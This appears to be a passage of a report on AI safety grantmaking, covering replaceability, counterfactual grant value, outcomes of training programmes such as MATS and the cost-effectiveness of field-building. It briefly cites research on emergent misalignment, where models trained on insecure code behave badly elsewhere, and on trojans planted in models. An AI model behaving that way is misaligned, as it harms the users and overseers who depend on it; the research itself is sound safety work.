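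Employers' needs may be changing. In its late-2025 interviews, MATS found that employers still preferred Iterators, but most technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI systems take over routine experiments. They also wanted more Amplifiers. Ryan Kidd of MATS said on the podcast Into AI Safety that training Amplifiers was an easy way to improve the field. MATS has not formally checked how accurate the employers' 2024 predictions were.

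Well-known agendas show how these kinds of work fit together. Six people wrote the 2017 paper that established RLHF for modern neural networks, and twenty wrote the 2022 paper that used it to make language models follow instructions. Engineers at many companies have since made it a standard part of training. A paper with eight authors introduced emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. Another group then traced the effect to "evil" personas that models had learned earlier in training.

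Debate began with a three-author paper in 2018. Others have since proved that honest strategies can win under idealised conditions, but in 2025 Dung and Mai knew of no state-of-the-art model trained with debate. Either too few people have worked on developing it, or it doesn't work well enough in practice.

Small groups started all three agendas, but this is weak evidence for concentrating funding, because almost every idea starts with a few people. If a funder had backed a hundred small groups, the successful agenda would still have come from one of them. The evidence would be stronger if funders could have identified these groups beforehand.

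RLHF made models more helpful as well as safer, so AI companies had a commercial reason to pay the many people who developed it. Debate costs more to run and has no proven commercial use, so its development may depend much more on safety funders.

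## What would have happened without the grant?

A grant makes little difference if the same work would have gone ahead without it, as the development of RLHF probably would have. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the work or another funder would have paid for it. Leading researchers are hard to replace but can usually find another funder, while newcomers are easier to replace but some will leave the field without support. Replaceability therefore does not favor concentrated or diffuse portfolios in general, and a funder has to estimate it for each grant.

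### Would someone else have done the work?

80,000 Hours made replaceability one of the main ideas in its early career advice. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations probably adds fewer than 100 saved lives, because another surgeon would have saved many of the same patients if she had not taken the job. The philosopher Will MacAskill (2014) used this kind of reasoning against the common view that people who want to do good should work for charities. A charity can often hire someone else, whereas a person who takes a high-paying job and donates much of the pay gives away money that the next candidate would probably have kept.

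80,000 Hours later decided that it had overstated the importance of replaceability. In its article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), Benjamin Todd apologised for sometimes presenting a "misleadingly simple view", which may have put people off jobs at valuable organisations. If a candidate turns down a job, the employer may find nobody else suitable at that salary, or its second choice may be much worse than its first. When the first choice accepts, the second is free to do something useful elsewhere.

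One hire can therefore set off a chain of moves. Suppose Ana, who would otherwise work outside the field, takes a job at an alignment group and produces 10 units. Luis would have produced 7 in that job. He instead joins another group and produces 5, taking a job in which Mei would have produced 4, and Mei leaves the field. Ana seems to add 10 units, or 3 if we compare her only with Luis. Across the whole chain, she adds (10 − 7) + (5 − 4) = 4. If Mei instead fills a post that would have stayed empty and produces 3 units there, Ana adds 7.

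80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* asks how many extra jobs of a given type are created, on average, when one more person is willing to do them. In 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd's rough guess is about half a job, but the figure could be anywhere between zero and one. He believes the number of British barristers is fixed, for example, so each new one keeps somebody else out. A fast-growing organisation may hire everyone who meets its standard, as quickly as its managers can cope, in which case a new recruit displaces nobody.

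Todd tells people choosing a career not to worry much about replaceability, because a correction of 50% is small compared with their uncertainty about how much good an organisation does. This advice is less useful to funders, because one applicant may have a 90% chance of getting the money elsewhere and another only a 20% chance. The grant is then eight times as likely to matter for the second applicant.

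### How much better is the first choice than the second?

80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) simulated hiring rounds of different sizes. As more people applied, the gap between the two best candidates shrank if ability followed a bell curve, but could grow if ability was lognormal, because a larger pool was more likely to include someone exceptional. In the lognormal case, the gap grew only if σ (the standard deviation of log ability) was above about 0.4. For physicists' career citations, σ is 0.9. If σ is also above 0.4 for research ability, the best applicant for a very competitive post may be especially hard to replace.

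A funder can lose much less than this gap suggests, because it can't be sure who is best. The table applies the earlier shrinkage formula to a typical pool of a hundred applicants, in which the best is about 0.36 standard deviations above the second best.

| σ | Output of the second-best applicant, compared with the best | Expected output of the funder's second choice, compared with its first, if its signal has a correlation of 0.5 with quality |
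|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 72% | 85% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 76% |
| 2.1 | 47% | 69% |

Employers see a difference between their first and second choices for a job. When a survey asked leaders of effective altruism organisations how much money would make them indifferent between the two, the median answer was $50,000 for a junior post and $225,000 for a senior one. But they were judging their own choices and never see what the second candidate would have achieved.

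The gaps between candidates are much smaller further down the list. In the lognormal simulation, the gap between the tenth and eleventh was a twentieth of the gap between the top two. A funder that makes many small grants could swap its last grantee for the first person it rejected and lose very little. It would lose much more if its strongest applicant took a job elsewhere.

### Would someone else have paid?

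Suppose a funder can afford only one of two grants of equal size. A star's project is worth 10 units and has a 90% chance of getting other funding. A newcomer's is worth 2 units and has a 20% chance. If the funder counts only work that would otherwise go unfunded, the star's grant is worth 10 × 0.1 = 1 unit and the newcomer's is worth 2 × 0.8 = 1.6.

However, if another funder would have paid, it now has that money to spend on something else. The full value of a grant is

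(1 − *p*) × *v* + *p* × *r*

where *p* is the chance that someone else would have paid, *v* is the value of the project and *r* is the value of what the other funder does with the money it saves.

| What the other funder does with the saved money | Value of the star's grant | Value of the newcomer's grant |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it unspent | 1 | 1.6 |
| Spends half of it, on work worth 0.75 | 1.68 | 1.75 |
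| Funds a project worth 1.5 | 2.35 | 1.9 |

Funding the star is better if the money this saves another funder buys work worth more than about 0.86 units. If every funder quickly spends all its money on projects close to its funding bar, paying for the star lets another funder pay for the next project in line.

AI safety funders may not spend the saved money quickly. 80,000 Hours reports that Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, told prospective grantmakers that if his organisation hires one fewer of them, the millions that person would have given away usually "just sit in an account for another year". Staff who are too busy to spend the existing budget will probably be slow to spend savings too. The money still has some value if Coefficient can use it well later.

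Delay also matters if the other funder would eventually pay for the original project. Suppose the star would have to wait a year for that money, which would reduce the value of her project by a fifth. Funding her now would add another 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 units, raising the value of her grant to 2.8 even if the other funder wastes the money it saves. Avoiding the same delay would add only 0.08 units to the value of the newcomer's grant.

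The chance that someone else would fund a researcher also depends on which funder is considering the grant. Coefficient provided well over half of the field's philanthropic money up to 2024, by one estimate that 80,000 Hours cites. A small foundation considering a well-known researcher can therefore reasonably expect Coefficient to consider her too, but Coefficient has much less reason to think that another funder could replace one of its large grants. If two foundations each assume the other will fund a researcher, she may get nothing, so a funder should ask about the other's plans before relying on it.

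### What would the grantees have done?

Without a grant, a leading alignment researcher would often take a well-paid job at an AI company. If she would do safety research there, the grant adds only the difference in value between that work and the funded project. A project worth 10 units adds 4 if her work at the company would have been worth 6. The grant adds more if she would otherwise have worked on making models more capable. The company may also hire someone else in her place, and that person's old job may then need to be filled.

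Coefficient's seed grant to the two lab researchers is hard to judge because, without it, they might have taken one of their other offers and done safety research there. Catherine Brewer's account is evidence that the grant changed what the researchers did, but it doesn't describe the other offers, so we can't tell from it how much good the change did.

A grantmaker's advice can also change what people do. 80,000 Hours describes one who travelled abroad and persuaded a researcher to leave a corporate job and help run a safety organisation. Another, Julian Hazell, suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy start a fellowship, and Coefficient paid for it. The institute had already considered the idea, so it might have gone ahead later, but it decided to do so then because of Hazell's encouragement and the money.

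For newcomers, the best evidence comes from MATS, which asked participants in its summer 2023 programme what they would otherwise have done that summer and let them choose more than one answer. Half said they might have done research on their own, 46% might have studied or practised on their own, and 41% might have worked at a technology company. Thirteen of the 60 would probably have done research with a mentor anyway. One would have worked remotely with the same mentor, and another would have helped with research on making models more capable.

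Seventeen participants answered an optional question about how useful their alternative to MATS would have been. Nine said "somewhat less" useful than MATS and eight said "much less". These answers suggest the programme made the summer more useful for many people, but they don't show how many would have left the field without it. Only a minority of participants answered, and some of them hoped for further support from MATS.

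A participant's counterfactual impact differs from the programme's. MATS accepted 69 of 461 applicants for its initial training that summer. If an accepted applicant had declined, MATS could often have offered the place to someone nearly as good, although one mentor took nobody because no applicant met the required standard. Without the programme, everyone would have needed another plan.

Founders may be especially hard to replace, because the jobs they create might not exist without them. Suppose a founder hires ten people who each produce 1 unit. Otherwise, six would have produced 0.8 units each at other safety organisations, and four would have worked outside the field. The new organisation therefore adds 6 × 0.2 + 4 × 1 = 5.2 units, not 10, before counting the founder's own work and any replacements at the other organisations. It adds less if someone else was about to start a similar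 group.

### When new talent displaces old

The collapse of the Soviet Union provides unusually good evidence of what happens when many talented researchers enter a field with few new jobs. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran studied 336 Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States, where 29,392 American mathematicians were already publishing. From 1992 to 2008, the newcomers published an average of 20 more papers each than the Americans.

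Soviet and American mathematicians had worked largely apart for decades and specialised in different fields, so Borjas and Doran could compare Americans whose earlier work overlapped with Soviet research to those whose work did not. An American whose mix of fields perfectly matched the Soviet one published 0.13 fewer papers a year after 1992 than one whose mix was unrelated to it. Over 17 years, the difference was 2.2 papers, about a third of the average American's output. But such a close match was rare. The average American thesis adviser had a correlation of only 0.09 with the Soviet mix, which implies a loss of about 0.2 papers over the same period.

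Early-career mathematicians were hurt most. For those with less than ten years' experience, complete overlap with the Soviets' work roughly tripled the chance that they would stop publishing at any given time. The quarter of Americans whose work overlapped most with the Soviets' also wrote about 15% to 20% fewer highly cited papers. Americans who wrote papers with an émigré avoided that loss but didn't produce more highly cited papers than before.

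Borjas and Doran then used the Americans' output before 1992 to predict how many papers they would have published each year from 1992 to 1999.

| Group | Predicted papers a year | Actual papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Americans who overlapped most (top quarter) | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Americans who overlapped least (bottom quarter) | 901 | 1,253 |
| Soviet émigrés | none | 371 |
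| Total | 9,482 | 9,245 |

The total number of papers was slightly below the prediction, but the difference was not statistically significant. The émigrés' papers had roughly made up for the drop in the Americans' output. A second calculation, covering 1992 to 2008, put the total 284 papers a year above the prediction, also not a significant difference. The predictions are rough, since they were also far off for the Americans whose work overlapped least with the émigrés'. Paper counts are an imperfect measure too, and the émigrés' students published more than other students at the same institutions. The study is good evidence of displacement, but it can't show whether American mathematics became better or worse.

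Borjas and Doran favour the explanation that the number of research jobs barely changed. Between 1990–91 and 1994–95, full-time faculty with doctorates in PhD-granting mathematics departments rose only from 6,008 to 6,147, and at the leading 82 institutions they fell from 3,740 to 3,613. The head of Harvard's mathematics department and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle into American mathematics, but all of them refused. If the foundations had paid for more posts, more of the Americans might have stayed in research.

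### Are alignment's positions fixed?

The number of jobs in alignment is much less fixed than it was in American mathematics. Technical AI safety staff doubled between 2022 and 2025 by McAleese's estimates, while those mathematics departments grew by about 2% in four years. Philanthropic budgets are also rising fast, and large AI companies can hire many more researchers. A talented newcomer is therefore less likely to push someone else out of the field.

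Some positions are scarce even when money is plentiful. In 2023, MATS was short of money, but it considered its mentors' time the main limit on how many people it could accept. In the 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd accepted that people become more replaceable when organisations can't create enough useful roles, because anyone who misses out on a job may have nowhere else to go. Attention can also be scarce. If senior researchers can read only a certain number of papers, they will stop following some older lines of research when a lot of good new work appears.

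The effect of a grant depends on whether mentoring, desk space or money for living costs is scarce. If a mentor has room for only four people, paying a fifth applicant's living costs will either leave that person without a mentor or displace someone else. Paying for a research manager adds a position if it frees enough of the mentor's time for a fifth person. If desks and mentors are already available, applicants may need only money for living costs.

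### Did other funders refuse for a good reason?

A grant is more likely to matter when the project is unlikely to get other funding, but that can also be a sign that the project is poor. A funder looking for work that nobody else will support faces adverse selection, because other funders have already funded the good projects and those left are worse than average. Some projects lack money because other funders found a serious problem with them.

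Suppose half of all projects like the newcomer's are worth 4 units and half are worth nothing, and each funder judges a project correctly 70% of the time. If one funder likes the project, it has a 70% chance of being good and an expected value of 2.8 units. If the funder then learns that another funder independently rejected it, the chance falls to 50% and the value to 2. A second independent rejection lowers the chance to 30% and the value to 1.2. If the newcomer still has a 20% chance of other funding, the grant adds an expected 0.96 units, slightly less than the star's grant.

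A rejection is weaker evidence if the other funder had no time to review the project or considered it outside its remit. Two rejections may count as little more than one if the second funder followed the first. 80,000 Hours takes adverse selection seriously and wants grantmakers to find out why others rejected a project. It also argues that philanthropy is not an efficient market, because good projects are often hard to spot and a grantmaker may be the first to notice one.

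Some funders think the danger of adverse selection is exaggerated. *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence*, by an anonymous grantmaker who mostly gives less than $50,000 at a time, lists it among the things its author considers not particularly important. In the author's experience, many of the best cheap projects go unfunded while large sums go to prestigious projects that are easy to explain. The author prefers to fund people already seen doing good work, which provides information that a rejected application may lack.

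The essay gives no results for the author's past grants, so it is hard to tell whether the overlooked projects were better. The author also rejects most current work on interpretability, testing models for dangerous abilities, and controlling models that may be misaligned. Someone with such unusual views will find many neglected projects. Other funders' refusals are weak evidence about the quality of these projects if the author's views are right, but if they are wrong, the author is especially exposed to adverse selection.

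One reader of the essay replied that funders who ignore other people's judgements while looking for neglected work will overestimate their grantees, and that those who defer too much will count the same opinion several times and repeat each other's mistakes. A funder can reduce both risks by writing down its own assessment before asking other funders who said no what they knew and why they declined.

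## What do programmes that train new researchers achieve?

Training programmes have helped many people into AI safety work, but nobody has measured how many of them would have entered the field anyway. A place on a programme costs much less than a year of an experienced researcher's time, so training people may add more research than paying those already in the field, even if only a few participants join because of the programme.

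### The multiplier argument

A funder can pay for a year of research, or spend the same money on recruiting and training people who may then do research for many years. The case for training is known as the multiplier argument. The research gained per dollar is

*s* × *n* × *y* × *q* / *c*

Here *s* is the share of participants who stay in the field, *n* is the share of those who would not have entered it anyway, *y* is how many years each of them works, *q* is the quality of their work compared with that of researchers the funder could pay directly, and *c* is the cost per participant. Because *s*, *n*, *y* and *q* are multiplied together, a programme achieves little if any one of them is close to zero.

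When raising money for MATS's 2026 programmes, Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800, so $1 million pays for about 25. Suppose that 80% stay in the field, 10% of those who stay would otherwise have worked outside it, each works for five years, and their work is half as valuable as an established researcher's. Twenty fellows then stay, and the two who would otherwise have worked outside the field produce ten years of research, worth five years of an established researcher's time. At the earlier estimate of $300,000 a year, spending $1 million directly on established researchers buys 3.3 years. Training is the better choice in this example if at least 7% of the fellows who stay would otherwise have worked outside the field.

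Programmes can also help people start sooner. If the other 18 fellows each begin six months earlier, they add nine years of work, worth 4.5. Kidd wrote that this kind of acceleration is the main goal of MATS, in a reply to *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an evaluation specialist's audit of 17 programmes.

However, the $40,800 probably leaves out the funded extension, since a summer fellow's stipend and computing budget already come to $27,000. At the rates MATS advertised for autumn 2026, a six-month extension costs about $94,000 in stipend and computing. If four-fifths of fellows continue, the average cost per fellow rises to about $116,000. The $1 million then adds about 3.3 years of research, counting both the new recruits and the earlier starts, no more than it would buy if spent directly on research. Fellows also do research during the extension, so this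 comparison somewhat understates what training achieves.

Someone also has to pay the new researchers. Two people working for five years at $300,000 a year each cost $3 million. If the original funder pays them, it spends $4 million in total to gain five years' worth of research, or 1.25 years per $1 million. The multiplier argument is much stronger if an AI company, a university or a government pays the later salaries, or if the funder has more money than good researchers to spend it on.

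### What MATS alumni do afterwards

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two alumni responded, 46% of those surveyed. Of those who responded, 49% were working or interning on alignment and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Two-thirds had published alignment research during or since the programme, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong.

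Alumni whose careers had gone well may have been more likely to answer, so the 78% figure may be too high. The share of all alumni who worked on alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't answer did, to 90%, if all of them did.

MATS also asked alumni what difference the programme had made. In 78% of cases, they said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it, so the figure includes people who merely thought this possible. Some 24% said that MATS had brought their publication forward by at least a month. The founder of the research organisation Timaeus thought that something like its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. All these answers are self-reported. People can't observe the career they would otherwise have had, and those who enjoyed a programme may give it too much credit.

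About 30% of the alumni would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suspects that people this motivated would often have entered alignment research on their own, so MATS may be mistaking good selection for good training. But their willingness to work unpaid could also show how much they valued having a mentor.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. Of the 106 people whose cohort could be identified, the MATS selection analysis classes 95% as working at an AI safety organisation and 81% as working at a leading AI company, but its written summary gives much lower figures for safety organisations. The categories must also overlap, so these employment figures are not very reliable.

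The answers about how MATS had helped are more useful. Respondents most often mentioned better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). Better skills let the field do more research. A stronger CV may only help one candidate get a job that another would have done equally well, although it can also save employers time.

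When recruiting for summer 2026, MATS reported that it had supported 446 fellows, about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, and around 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups. A few months later, it counted 527 alumni and said the 80% figure covered only those who had graduated before 2025.

This figure is plausible. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go* (Clay) also found that around 80% of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, were still in AI safety. Clay describes the result as preliminary, but he looked the alumni up instead of surveying them, which avoids much of the opt-in bias. About a fifth of the alumni had done at least one other fellowship, so several programmes can count the same person as a success.

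Even if the 80% figure is accurate, a funder can't use it to work out how much MATS added, because there is no comparison group. MATS accepts a small fraction of its applicants, and many of those it accepts would probably do well without it. If 75% of equally promising people entered the field without MATS, the programme would have raised the share by only 5 percentage points, compared with 50 points if 30% did.

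### Results from other programmes

None of the 17 programmes in Thomas-Walters's audit had published any comparison group, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. She estimates that funders have put at least $70 million into such programmes.

BlueDot Impact has raised $35 million for its courses and other work. It says that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but Thomas-Walters could find no definition of those roles, no number of graduates and no method. In an earlier, more informative analysis, BlueDot estimated that of 105 course participants who had gone into AI safety, 20 would not be working in the field without the course. It based this on their career plans in 2022 and their survey answers in 2024. BlueDot thought it had helped the other 85 find good opportunities and do better work. The 20 are 19% of the group, above the 7%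 break-even in the MATS example, but the estimate depends on participants' own accounts.

AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme in which teams work on a research project, was the only one in the audit that commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The assessors looked up 101 participants from three online camps. Twenty-one had published on AI or AI safety for the first time after the camp, not counting their camp project. The assessors removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

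From this, the assessors estimated that 5% to 10% of participants become safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 each. Under the assumptions in the MATS example, each new recruit costs about $500,000. The camp cost little partly because it was online and part-time. But it mostly reaches people earlier in their careers, and some go on to MATS, so the two programmes partly depend on each other. The assessors warned that participants were already interested in AI safety and might have started publishing anyway.

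The Anthropic Fellows programme pays people to do safety research with the company's staff for four months. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, over 65% have published work from their fellowship, and over 35% have joined the company full-time to work on AI safety. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports that the first cohort lasted six months and that more than 80% of its 10 to 15 members produced papers. The lower share since then may reflect the shorter programme, less selective admissions or unfinished papers.

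Each fellow costs roughly $120,000 before mentors' time, including a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing. Some of the fellows who joined Anthropic might have got a job there anyway, but the programme may have helped the company recognise them.

Kairos, which runs a remote mentoring programme and supports university groups, has raised $50 million. It found about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at leading AI safety organisations after its programmes, and believes it was the main route into the field for a large share of them. Kairos doesn't say what share of all past participants these 80 people represent, although it now expects to accept well over 500 people in a single round of its mentoring programme alone.

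### How many research years does $1 million buy?

The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) compares field-building with paying researchers directly. It measures both in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done now by a machine learning research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them).

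The model estimates each participant's research over the next 60 years:

QARYs per participant = *e* × *a* × ∫₀⁶⁰ *h*(*t*) *r*(*t*) *p*(*t*) *d*(*t*) *k*(*t*) d*t*

Here *e* is the weight for the person's job and *a* is their ability. The integral contains the hours they spend on research (*h*), the relevance of their topic (*r*), their productivity (*p*), a discount for later work (*d*) and the chance that they are still in AI (*k*). The Center calculates the total with and without the programme and divides the difference by the cost.

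In the simplest example, a $100,000 programme reaches 100 researchers and gives each a 1% chance of switching from irrelevant work to adversarial robustness for the next 60 years. Each participant is expected to add 0.01 × 60 = 0.6 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), so the programme adds 60 QARYs, or 600 per $1 million.

The Center applied the model to three events at the NeurIPS conference: a $65,000 contest to detect trojans (hidden behaviours planted in an AI model), a $110,000 workshop and a $5,200 social event. The table shows QARYs per $1 million after each adjustment.

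| Stage of the calculation | Contest | Workshop | Social event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 1,800 | 3,100 | 34,000 |
| Weighting participants by job | 690 | 6,500 | 77,000 |
| Adding ability and relevance | 5,500 | 47,000 | 394,000 |
| Adding productivity, time discount and people leaving AI | 390 | 3,300 | 29,000 |

The two baselines are much lower. Paying a talented scientist $500,000 to work on trojans for a year yields about 170 QARYs per $1 million, and paying a PhD student $250,000 over five years yields 35.

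Most of the 74-fold gap between the contest and the social event comes from the first two rows. The 19-fold gap in the first row is mostly due to cost, which was about $15 per participant for the social event and $300 for the contest. Weighting by job then widens the gap about sixfold, because a professor counts as much as ten scientists or a hundred engineers in the model, and the contest attracted many more engineers. The adjustment in the third row narrows the gap by about a third, and the one in the last row reduces all three results about 14-fold without changing their order.

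The social event's result also depends on a tiny effect lasting for years. The Center counted roughly anyone who stayed for more than five minutes as a participant. There were about 350 participants, at a cost of $15 each, and the model assigns each an average of 0.4 QARYs. If the event influenced people's research only a hundredth as much, its result would fall to 290 QARYs per $1 million. That would still be higher than the scientist's result, but a funder can't spend $10 million on conference socials and expect the same return. In the Center's own calculations, the workshop scales up better.

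The relevance figures are especially uncertain. For the contest, the Center assumed that half of most contenders' research was already on trojans and that the contest would shift another 2% towards the topic. It based such figures on practitioners' opinions, adjusted them for consistency, and acknowledges that this method is not robust. A result can differ more than a thousandfold between two plausible views about relevance. A hypothetical contest with a smaller budget and a topic ten times as relevant scores 9,900 instead of 390.

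Field-building does not always beat direct funding in the model. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* estimates 340 QARYs per $1 million for undergraduate research stipends, 140 for a university group, 19 for a summer course and 4.7 for the Atlas Fellowship, a $9 million programme for high-school students that also had other aims. The model values research 20% less for each year of delay, so a year of research today is worth as much as six in eight years' time. This greatly lowers the estimates for programmes with participants as young as high-school students. The model also gives no value to work by politicians or lobbyists, which some programmes try to encourage.

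Readers doubted the baselines. One did not understand how paying one scientist for a year could produce 84 QARYs. The explanation was that the scientist is ten times as able as average and works on a topic ten times as relevant, which gives 100 before small deductions for time and productivity. For the PhD student, the model also applies a weight of 0.1 for the job and about 0.5 for productivity, so five years of work yield only 8.7 QARYs. Another reader could not find the tenfold ability weight in the public code, where every ability setting appeared to be 1.

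The result depends heavily on the ability weight. A scientist of average ability would yield only 17 QARYs per $1 million. With the σ of 1.5 and the 0.5 correlation used in the earlier selection example, a candidate at the 99th percentile of a funder's ranking is expected to be 4.3 times as good as average and would yield about 73. These changes make direct funding look worse.

Another assumption, by contrast, strongly favours events over direct funding. The model counts the benefits of events for up to 60 years, but those of direct funding only until the grant ends. A PhD student who spends five years on a safety topic is surely more likely to keep working on it than someone who dropped in on a social event. The model therefore can't show that field-building beats direct funding, though it shows how cheap an event can be compared with a salary.

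### Coefficient Giving's survey

Asya Bergal works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds field-building, which the foundation calls capacity-building. The team has 11 staff and gave away over $150 million in 2025. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) argues that many people joining large safety organisations would achieve more by founding or joining field-building groups. In 2021, Bergal thought her field-building grants did several times, perhaps ten times, as much good as her technical ones. She now sees much better technical projects to fund, but still thinks people greatly undervalue field-building.

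Her main evidence is two surveys, from 2020 and 2023, of people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. The 2023 survey had 329 respondents, including staff of AI companies and safety organisations as well as promising newcomers. When asked to name the four most important influences on their current career path, without a list to choose from, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding.

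| Influence named without prompting | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

Bergal cautions that her team found some respondents through the organisations it was evaluating, and that people may have thought of Coefficient's grantees because Coefficient was asking. She also notes that the answers mainly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new and small.

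The survey can't show the rate of return, because nearly everyone in it had stayed in the field or seemed likely to enter it. The 82 people who named the university groups would be 8% of the students who had passed through them if there had been 1,000, but less than 0.2% if there had been 50,000. The survey would look the same in both cases. To estimate the return, a funder would also need to know how many students joined, what the groups cost and how many of the 82 would have entered the field anyway.

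A single success can also have several causes. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Bergal that personal grants had removed his worries about money, that Apollo would not exist without MATS, and that philanthropists had provided its starting capital. If he needed all of these, each programme could correctly claim that Apollo depended on it, but adding up those claims would count Apollo several times.

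Such stories show that small interventions can change careers. Neel Nanda expected to go into finance until a call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him to explore AI safety, and he later nearly accepted a full-time job at the trading firm Jane Street. Bergal chose her examples because those people had succeeded, so the examples can't show how often such calls work.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thinks MATS has been at least as good a way to increase safety research as Redwood. He isn't sure how many of the people Bergal wants to recruit could run a field-building organisation, but thinks those who could should strongly consider it. His opinion is informed, but it isn't a measurement of either approach.

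### Comparing accepted and rejected applicants

Thomas-Walters proposes that programmes compare the later careers of applicants they narrowly accepted and those they narrowly rejected, an approach economists call a regression discontinuity design. The two groups should be very similar, so a large difference in their careers would probably be due to the programme. She suggests checking who is working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a second measure. Both are often public, so the study wouldn't depend on surveys, but programmes would need consent or another lawful basis for using old applications.

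A single programme is probably too small for a study comparing applicants on either side of the cut-off. Suppose a study follows 60 people on each side and finds that 80% of those accepted and 60% of those rejected are in the field. The estimated effect is 20 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 36. With 600 people on each side, it would run from about 15 to 25. Several programmes would therefore have to combine their data. MATS would be harder to include because its mentors choose their own fellows, so it has no single clear cut-off score.

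Kidd objects to a stronger test, in which MATS would choose at random among good applicants. He says that mentors volunteer their time and want to work with the best people, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. A study of past applicants would avoid the first problem, because MATS would not have to change whom it admits. Kidd also says that Coefficient has done several detailed internal studies of MATS, but it has not published them.

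The proposed comparison would measure the effect on people near the cut-off, not on the strongest participants. A commenter who works with the training programme ML4Good believes the best three people in a group of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters replies that these are also the people most likely to succeed without help. The effect near the cut-off is the right one to measure for a funder deciding whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, because the extra places would go to people close to the cut-off.

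Rejected MATS applicants may join another fellowship. Comparing them with accepted applicants would then show how much better MATS is than the alternatives. That helps a funder choose between programmes, but it would understate what training achieves compared with no training.

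## What happens to research when the field grows?

Research usually speeds up when a field gains people, but by less than the increase in headcount. Newcomers may repeat work others are already doing, or find nobody has time to supervise them. As the number of papers grows, researchers turn more often to the ones they already know. A field that grows quickly can also lose knowledge its older members had no time to pass on. A funder who assesses each grant separately can easily miss these losses, because they partly affect researchers other than the grantee.

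### Stepping on toes

Economists call the duplication of research the "stepping on toes" effect. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, uses a model in which knowledge grows at the rate

*R*^λ × *A*^−β

*R* is the number of researchers and *A* is the stock of ideas they already have. λ measures how much researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and if it is below 1, progress less than doubles. λ applies to adding people to a whole field, unlike the earlier exponent α, which applied to giving one researcher more money. β measures how much harder new ideas are to find as knowledge builds up.

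*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75. At that value, the doubling of technical AI safety staff that McAleese estimated between 2022 and 2025 would have sped up research by 68%, and the next recruit would add three-quarters as much as the average researcher.

| λ | Progress with twice the researchers | Progress with ten times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 times | 1.6 times |
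| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times |
| 0.75 | 1.7 times | 5.6 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times |

Economists have defended values across most of this range. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, put the lowest plausible value at about 0.5. They multiplied a cautious estimate of the return on research spending (30%) by research's share of output (2.2%), then divided by the growth rate of productivity (1.25%). A meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves found an average of only about 0.2, which *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) interprets as a sign that researchers cannot easily work in parallel. But the estimates in the meta-analysis tended to be higher when economists measured research by the number of workers, which is a more relevant measure for funders who support researchers.

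We can't tell from the long-run history of research how much duplication slows progress. The effective number of researchers worldwide grew about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. Duplication could explain some of this, but Jones shows that American data also fit a λ of 1, meaning no duplication, if ideas have become much harder to find. If ideas are harder to find, a funder gets less from any portfolio, whereas duplication gets worse only when more people work at the same time.

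Some duplication is deliberate. Jones and Williams give the example of companies racing to patent a more powerful computer chip. Alignment researchers have less to gain from patents, so they probably duplicate each other's work mostly by accident, because they don't know what others are doing or because the same next step looks obvious to everyone.

*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes an unusually clear case of duplicated work among AI agents that were improving a piece of software. A coordinating agent proposed three different tasks, but the experimenters had set up the system to withhold them from the three agents doing the work. All three wrote code for the same feature, and none of them improved the score. Human researchers have more varied training and ideas than these agents, so they should overlap less. Funders could also reduce duplication cheaply by publishing what their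 grantees plan to do. Some repetition is useful, though, because a second group may find an error or succeed where the first failed.

### Are later recruits less able?

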